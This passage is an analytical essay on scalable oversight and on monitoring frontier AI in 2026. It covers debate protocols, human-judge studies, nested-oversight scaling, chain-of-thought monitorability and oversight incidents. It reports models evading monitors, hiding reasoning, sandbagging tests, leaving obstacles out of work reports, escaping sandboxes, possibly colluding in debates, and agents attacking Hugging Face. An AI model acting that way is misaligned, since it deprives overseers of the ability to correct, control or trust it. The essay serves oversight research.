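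The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. No real players are perfect, and Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE contains questions outside P.

The same paper reports a small experiment in which an image-recognition program, acting as judge, had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few of its pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without this rule the honest side won only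 74.4 percent of games with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, which gave the honest debater an advantage it would not have in most arguments between people.

In amplification, a related method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. In theory, it can answer the same class of questions as debate. But it relies on the person to think of the right smaller questions, whereas in a debate the opponent looks for the weak point.

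### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because he could tell which half of the range contained the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases where he can't. It calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with an example credited to a 2020 post by Barnes.

A fast test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is hopeless for one so much longer than RSA-250. He guesses a range, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until one number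 is left. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so the judge rules for Alice even though her original claim is false.

In this example the judge could run the fast test herself, but there may be no such test for a false claim about a drug or a company's accounts. A dishonest debater could then win by making the argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments appeared in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

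*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposed rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining how and why every part works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have Bob estimate probabilities, so he no longer has to choose which part of Alice's claim to attack. Alice, now the prover, still splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She gains in that round only if his probability was wrong in the direction she named. The part she picked becomes the next topic, and at the end a person judges one small claim directly.

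Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into four ranges and neither of them knows which one contains a factor. Bob gives each of her four claims a 75 percent chance of being true, but he is certain that they are not all true. Alice now has to show that one of his numbers is badly wrong. Since she doesn't know which claim is false, she will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, it will probably be off by only about 6. Her gains stay small, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

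Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average against any dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win if she can answer every part of her argument correctly and the argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

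For example, suppose two-thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. A few of them could be worthless without changing the majority result, and ρ is 4. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 1,000. Its conclusion can be certainly false even if the doubt about each step is only one in 1,000, because exactly one step may be wrong without anyone knowing which, as in Alice's argument about the factors.

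The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. A safeguard should err in this direction, but the method could reject a long, correct argument that a complicated machine is safe. It may also require a lot of computation. The estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover can also be very small. If ρ is 4 and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the reward is about one four-millionth of a point, which would be hard to detect in any real training process.

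### When people do the judging

In 2023 and 2024 several teams tested simple debates between chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Most of the studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate as the consultants improved.

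This comparison overstates the advantage of debate, because a real AI system usually argues for the answer it favours, and that answer is often right. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with the stronger model arguing for the answer it favoured and weak language models as judges. Debate had no consistent overall advantage. It helped when the stronger model was wrong but did some harm when that model was right.

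Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with human judges. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, then again after talking to a chatbot they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

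People were right about 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent with the chatbot. But the chatbot's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so people would have been right more often if they had copied it. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It did help when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a guardian most needs help, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

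In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75 percent of the time, and then searched the internet for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. People with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and people without it 74 percent. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, both groups were about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

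Doing the research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even in a later group that could earn 15 dollars for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any of the AI's claims took it as support for its conclusion. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73 percent correct. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers made the others less accurate, but the result is consistent with that.

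In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were right less often, which makes the earlier result look weaker. The successful participants may have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy will help less as models come to know everything their supervisors know.

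These studies show that a human judge may be a poor match for the faultless judge in the theorem. They don't show that debate fails with people, because neither tested a full debate and they used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Hiding which answer the AI favours would reduce the bias, but a judge deciding whether an AI system is telling the truth about its own aims will usually know what the system claims.

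### Rating the supervisor and the system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that predicts results in chess. If an overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

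Equal ratings give 50 percent, and an overseer 400 points behind has a chance of one in 11.

Engels and colleagues used 14 language models, each with a general rating based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The models played four games against one another: a party game with a hidden traitor, a debate before a judge, a search for planted faults in computer programs, and a role-played attempt by an AI system to escape its monitor. The researchers gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent.

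General ability helped one side more than the other, and which side depended on the setup. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the game with planted faults, ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because more capable attackers produced working faults more often, though these were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

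Recchia and colleagues doubt that the result for debate is as encouraging as it looks. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so more capable judges may have already known the answers and not needed to follow the arguments. People need judges who can rule correctly on questions those judges could not answer alone.

Engels and colleagues next considered chains of oversight, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, people trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next, until they reach the system they wanted to control. Every link must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of each link's chance of success.

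One weak link can therefore make a whole chain unreliable. If each of ten links succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chain succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If one of the ten succeeds only half the time, the chain's success rate falls to about 46 percent, and perfecting the other nine would raise it only to 50 percent.

Shorter steps make each link safer but require more links. The table applies the formula to a system rated 800 points above the first trusted model in general ability. It assumes that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. The middle column is for a task that gives the overseer an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and the right-hand column is for a task that favours neither side.

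| Links in the chain | Task favours the overseer | Task favours neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 78% | below 0.001% |

With four links, each model oversees one that is only 200 points more capable. If the task favours the overseer, each link succeeds about 97 percent of the time. With 20 links, each link is even more reliable, but the chain is less reliable because more links can fail. If the task favours neither side, each link is more likely to fail than succeed, and adding links makes the chain more likely to fail. A chain can therefore help weaker models oversee much stronger ones only if the task already favours the overseer.

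Engels and colleagues used the ratings they had measured to estimate how often the best chain of overseers would succeed in overseeing a system rated 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates were 13.5 percent for the party game, 51.7 percent for debate, 10.0 percent for planted faults and 9.4 percent for the escape. The debate figure is close to the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

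The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart. A prompt had also told the models to play villains. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but they are low enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who plans to rely on such a chain. Engels and colleagues add that developers would have to succeed repeatedly. If each new chain had an 88 percent chance of success and one failure meant losing control for good, the chance of still being in control would fall below half with the sixth chain.

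### Adjusting caution to results

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on a judge winning arguments. An AI agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or asking a person. A panel of weaker overseers scores all the options too. The more an action's scores differ from those of the baseline, the larger its penalty, and the system takes the action with the highest value of

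usefulness − λ × penalty

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, a person or a program records the loss, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (full harm). The system then adds η × (loss − α) to λ, where α is the rate of harm people have decided to accept and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5 percent, one fully harmful action raises λ by the same amount that 19 harmless ones lower it.

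Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after *n* actions is at most α + *c*/*n*. The constant *c* depends on the starting value of λ, the size of the adjustments and how large λ must be to force the system back to the baseline every time. If α is 5 percent and *c* is 11, the limit is 16 percent after 100 actions and about 6 percent after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if an enemy chooses them. It also doesn't require any overseer to understand the agent.

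The guarantee requires that the baseline is always available and never harmful. The panel's scores for every other action must also differ at least slightly from its scores for the baseline, and the system must learn the true loss each time. The proof still holds if reports of that loss have some delay or random error.

In their main test, an agent made three attempts at each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the experimenters told it to hide a security flaw in its most thorough attempt. Its briefest attempt, which never contained a planted flaw, was the baseline. A weaker model scored each attempt in ten reviews. With α, the promised limit on harm, set at 5 percent, the system chose a flawed attempt 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 55.0 percent without oversight. It solved 14.3 percent of the problems, compared with 12.0 percent for the baseline alone and 29.0 percent without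 oversight. The method therefore met its limit on harm but lost most of the stronger attempt's extra usefulness.

The experimenters could supply the true losses because they had ordered the flaws themselves. With a technology nobody comprehends, some harm may go unnoticed. If the system misses half of the harmful actions and keeps the recorded rate at 5 percent, the real rate is about 10 percent, but the record shows no sign of the missed harm. There may also be no harmless baseline, as with the aircraft that can't safely stop in flight.

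Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls the long-run rate of harmful actions and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Limiting harmful actions to at most one in 20 is not enough if a single one could kill everyone. The method is a disciplined version of what Semmelweis did and needs the same conditions, above all that people can see, count and survive the harm.

### Who checks the guardian?

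Overman and Bayati also note that in practice a separate judge might have to estimate the losses, and that this judge may make mistakes. This raises the old objection that if one AI system guards people against another, somebody must check the guardian. If a third system does so, somebody must check that one too. The checking either never ends or ends with people, who by assumption don't comprehend the technology. This objection is the main argument for P4.

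A defender of AI guardians can reply that people need to verify only the first model, which is weak enough for them to test thoroughly, and the method by which each trusted model checks the next. If the first model is trustworthy and the method never lets an untrustworthy model through, every later model is trustworthy too, and people don't have to examine those models themselves. Similarly, people who trust a proof assistant's small kernel can accept a proof that none of them has read.

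The debate about primes supports this reply and, like the drug-dose filter, counts against P4. The judge could catch Alice without knowing how either system counted primes or being able to count them herself. The judge only had to understand the rules, some arithmetic and one small fact at the end.

The reply is much harder to establish for a whole chain of AI supervisors. A proof assistant's kernel applies fixed rules, so a correct kernel is as reliable on the last line of a proof as on the first. A model's approval of another model is a judgement that may be wrong, and each link adds another chance of error. People also have to verify the method before they have seen the systems on which it matters most. They can measure how well it works with today's models but have to extrapolate to stronger ones, as Engels and colleagues did.

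Even the mathematics behind a method needs checking. An earlier version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of those researchers found and corrected it. This supports the reply, because people were able to check the method, but anyone who had relied on the earlier version would have trusted an unproved guarantee. The corrected theorem still takes the judge's answers at the last step as the truth. The last step of a good debate should be far easier than a question about contract law, but how people performed in Recchia and colleagues' studies is a reason to test this.

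Another way to limit the checking is to let the AI system decide when it needs supervision. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model a system that can act alone or ask for supervision, and a person who can overrule it only when it asks. They prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the system gains by acting alone more often, the person is no worse off. One condition is that the system's incentives and the person's share a common structure, and they suggest that designers build the system's rewards to meet it. People would still have to know that the finished system had learned the intended incentives, which is a large part of what they wanted a guardian to find out.

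Shared errors are a more serious problem than the length of the chain. If a supervisor and the system it oversees learned from much the same text and both treat a dangerous solvent as harmless, the supervisor will approve a plan that uses it. A debate won't help, because neither side will object to the solvent, so the judge will never hear about it. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters so that they are equally strong, but this also makes them more likely to miss the same things.

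Adding supervisors from the same family may therefore achieve little, just as a second expert who repeats the first gives a novice no new evidence. Supervisors trained on different data, or simple instruments that measure the solvent's effects directly, would help more. Engels and colleagues assume in their calculation that the links are independent, and they warn that dependence could make the real result better or worse. If ten links each succeed 90 percent of the time and fail independently, the chain succeeds 35 percent of the time. If they all fail in the same situations, the chain succeeds 90 percent of the time, but no link will catch what another has missed.

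The two systems might also cooperate. Debate gives each a reason to expose the other only while one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues consider a system that tampers with the debate software so that both sides always win, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. A judge can't rule out cooperation by reading the debate, because two systems that had agreed on a lie could still argue about everything else.

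## How far can people understand and monitor frontier AI at the end of 2026?

A judge who suspects that two AI systems are cooperating needs evidence beyond their argument. Developers of frontier AI can look for patterns in a model's internal activity, read the reasoning it writes before answering, and record what it does. During 2026, the written reasoning became less reliable evidence, and the records grew faster than people could read them.

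### Hidden mechanisms

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a trained model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole works. The results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI and get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

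Pachocki is most concerned about generalisation, which is how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of it, and he thinks nobody is likely to produce one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks checking how a model behaves is arguably even more important at present than the techniques for training it to behave well.

Interpretability researchers have had some success in working out what happens inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", internal patterns for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" became active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit",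 the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Like Semmelweis with chlorine, they had found an intervention that reliably changed the outcome.

The same research gives a reason to distrust what models write about themselves. To add 36 and 59, the model used one process to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its reply described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, rather than the two processes it had used.

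These methods gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the short prompts they tried. Models now sometimes write tens of thousands of words of reasoning on a single task. Interpretability research has shown that people can understand parts of a model, but it is far from explaining everything a frontier agent does in an afternoon.

People may not need a full explanation of a model to safeguard it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's first layer of monitoring is a set of activation probes, which look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. A probe can give a useful warning without explaining what caused it. But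 engineers usually build probes from examples of the behaviour they want to catch, so probes may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers have relied more on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model checks a model's written reasoning for unwanted aims or actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations, called this a unique opportunity for safety but said that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

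Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on how developers train the model. OpenAI rewards a model for the outcome of its reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look good.

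OpenAI found early on that monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last.

By September, Pachocki was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they are in effect grading some of the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning.

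OpenAI's measurements support him. Its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The longer technical document, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning.

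But OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Astra does misbehave less, a weaker monitor may matter less for now. OpenAI adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade.

The number of flags is hard to interpret, however, because it depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how much of that the monitor catches. Suppose an old model and a new one each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 of the old model's cases but only 40 of the new model's. The number of flags has halved, although the new model behaves no better. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so missed cases are unlikely to be the whole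 explanation for its lower count. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should also consider the limits of its monitoring.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

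凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on these results, reports that Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

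In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A newer model that AISI did not identify scored 32 percent.

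These results don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But the sandbox test is worrying because guardians would have to rely on watching actions if they could no longer trust the reasoning.

### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Developers can also make reasoning harder to read by changing a model's design. An ordinary reasoning model writes down each step and reads it back before working out the next. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that part of Astra instead uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. In this design, a block of the model passes its output back to itself several times before the model writes anything. Researchers sometimes call this intermediate output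 "neuralese", because the model can use it but people cannot read it.

According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the use of loops to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several critics accepted that Astra itself might not be much harder to read, but feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for legible reasoning.

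Pachocki also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote two months later, partly supports him. It found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that training by trial and error can make models better at controlling what they write. But it also found that some design changes improve unwritten reasoning. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, although it measured two imperfect proxies for monitorability.

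Unwritten reasoning of this kind is not beyond human comprehension in McGinn's sense. Nobody has shown that people lack the concepts to understand it. Some of it is opaque because companies have chosen a cheaper design, and they could choose one that is easier to read if they were willing to pay more or if their competitors had to do the same.

### When an explanation makes the monitor worse

In one AISI test, an AI monitor missed more violations when it had more evidence. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian report, describes a simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another, GPT-6 Astra, breaking security rules. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it could also read the full reasoning.

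OpenAI's published account of the test doesn't explain why the monitor got worse or say how many records it checked. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning made the violations look justified. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' studies also became more confident in wrong answers after reading material about those answers. Another possibility, which AISI raises, is that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective.

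Other experiments have found that models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava dispute what such figures mean. Their July 2026 paper showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful by the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. This is a good objection, since a doctor's notes can be honest and useful without recording everything that influenced her. It is less reassuring to a guardian, who may need to know about the very influence the model left out.

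Exame also mentions tests in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor would have missed by watching actions alone. Reading the reasoning therefore still works in some situations and does harm in others. A guardian needs to find out which situation she is in before relying on it, perhaps by checking how often monitors catch violations that researchers have planted.

Even that kind of test is weakened by models' increasing ability to recognise tests. In an OpenAI study, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. A lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easier to test, because the model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

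On 17 November 2026 OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in his blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which matters to supervisors who rely on such reports. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning has, or soon will have, little value where it matters. This goes further than the results, as he acknowledges that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

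Outside evaluators disagreed about how much more capable the new model was. On tests of dangerous biological knowledge, OpenAI's results suggested little progress, one outside group found large improvements, and another found mixed results. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. The groups may instead have measured different things, but nobody can tell which explanation is right without better tests. Such disagreements support the call by Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

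### Faster than people can check

The speed and volume of AI work also make it hard to monitor, and would do so even if every line of a model's reasoning were honest. The clearest figures come from AI companies' own research. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from AISI's directors to the British prime minister, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. According to its September post on the pace of AI development, the company used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures are hard for outsiders to check.

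*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work in mid-August. AISI's letter reports nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per researcher each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, though the two figures may not count the same things. A researcher who spent her whole day checking six days of agent work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

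OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This shows that somebody was paying attention to those tasks, but also that the agents often could not finish without help. If agents stop needing help, people will have fewer reasons to monitor them.

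Problems can already go unnoticed for a while. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Axios, says that in February Anthropic's researchers threw away three days of a model's training after finding unwanted behaviour. A later internal review found problems in more than 10 percent of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat. Anthropic had set these tasks itself, so the difficulty was how many there were, and people found the faults once they looked.

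AISI warns in its letter that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Mistakes that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. To save time, companies would be adopting the chains of supervisors whose weaknesses Engels and colleagues measured, whether or not anyone had shown that such chains worked.

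### What using AI does to the overseer

People who use AI agents may learn less, contrary to Collingridge's assumption that people learn about a technology by using it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software developers had to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. The half who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing faults, which overseers of AI-written code have to do.

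The trial measured what people learned in one short session, so it does not show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, and so is least prepared to step in when the machine fails.

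They argue that AI agents make this worse because the user usually has to oversee the agent too. She wants to finish her own work, but the agent keeps asking her to approve its actions, and the records she would need to read are long, technical and spread across several programs. After enough requests, she stops paying close attention. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. If developers train later models on people's approvals, a tired user who approves a bad action may teach the next model that it is acceptable.

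This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from studies of other kinds of automation or from developers' reports about themselves. Some of the decline may be harmless. Most drivers today could not repair a carburettor, but they can still tell when the car has stopped. By contrast, an overseer who no longer notices that an agent has deleted the wrong files can no longer oversee it, and her employer may not find out unless it tests her understanding directly.

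Mitchell and colleagues think better design could help. Developers could make agents pause at important decisions in a way that makes the user think. Employers could rotate overseers before they tire, train them to recognise fatigue, and give them enough work of their own to keep their skills. Each measure slows the work, though companies buy agents largely to speed it up.

The argument matters for P3, the premise that monitoring requires comprehension. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people can come to understand a technology less even when it stays the same, so they may lose the ability to monitor something they could monitor when they adopted it. Unlike a limit of the human mind, this loss can be reduced through training and better working conditions.

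### Who knew, and when

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack four days before the company running the agents knew that they were involved. It could notice the damage without understanding the agents, just as Mrs B's care home could notice a problem from an unpaid bill, but only after the harm had happened. The company was the guardian in this case, and as Wiener feared, it could switch the agents off but didn't have the information it needed in time.

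OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. According to Business Today, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. The result is promising, but OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened, so the replay may not show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar incident.

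A second incident provides better evidence, because nobody had arranged for the monitors to catch it. In September a model in training reached the live internet when it should not have been able to. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. One success doesn't show how many other incidents the monitors missed, since a missed incident produces no alert.

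OpenAI also changed what its models can access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and that it tests its barriers by having its strongest models try to break through them. OpenAI combines barriers, monitoring and better-behaved models so that the failure of one need not lead to disaster. This is Hansson's principle of several independent barriers, although all of them may be weaker against a model that can recognise tests, hide its aims and find software faults.

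Investigators of the July attack could read the agents' reasoning, which they may not be able to do next time. Peter Wildeford, policy director at a Washington think tank, told Kahn that this was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened. The reasoning served much the same purpose as the wreckage of the Comet. If models write down less of their reasoning, or learn to leave things out, people will find it harder to explain a failure even after noticing it.

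Outsiders often learn even later. Kahn reports that evidence emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed. AISI adds in its letter that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, so governments and independent researchers may wait a long time to learn what the models can do. In such cases, as at Three Mile Island, somebody understands the danger, but the people who need to act on it don't know about it.

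### Not yet understood, or impossible to understand?

None of this evidence shows that frontier AI is permanently beyond human comprehension. Pachocki describes the science as still young and its problems as "not necessarily insurmountable". He hopes to combine the written reasoning with monitors that have access to a model's internal activity, and to learn more about how different kinds of training affect what models write. These research projects may fail, but nobody has proved them impossible.

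There is also some evidence that people can learn concepts that a machine discovered first. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing itself. They showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who then solved more positions of the same kind than before. This shows that a concept isn't beyond human understanding just because it came from a machine. But the researchers selected ideas that seemed teachable, and chess is much simpler than the world, so people may still be unable to learn some of the concepts that machines discover.

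This evidence gives at most partial support to P5, the premise that some technology exceeds human comprehension now or will in the foreseeable future. If comprehension means explaining, predicting and noticing faults, people can do some of this for some of frontier AI's behaviour, and they are best at noticing faults. If P5 means that people could never form the necessary concepts, the evidence does not support it.

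In their 30 November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), AISI's directors say they believe, while remaining highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times also quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

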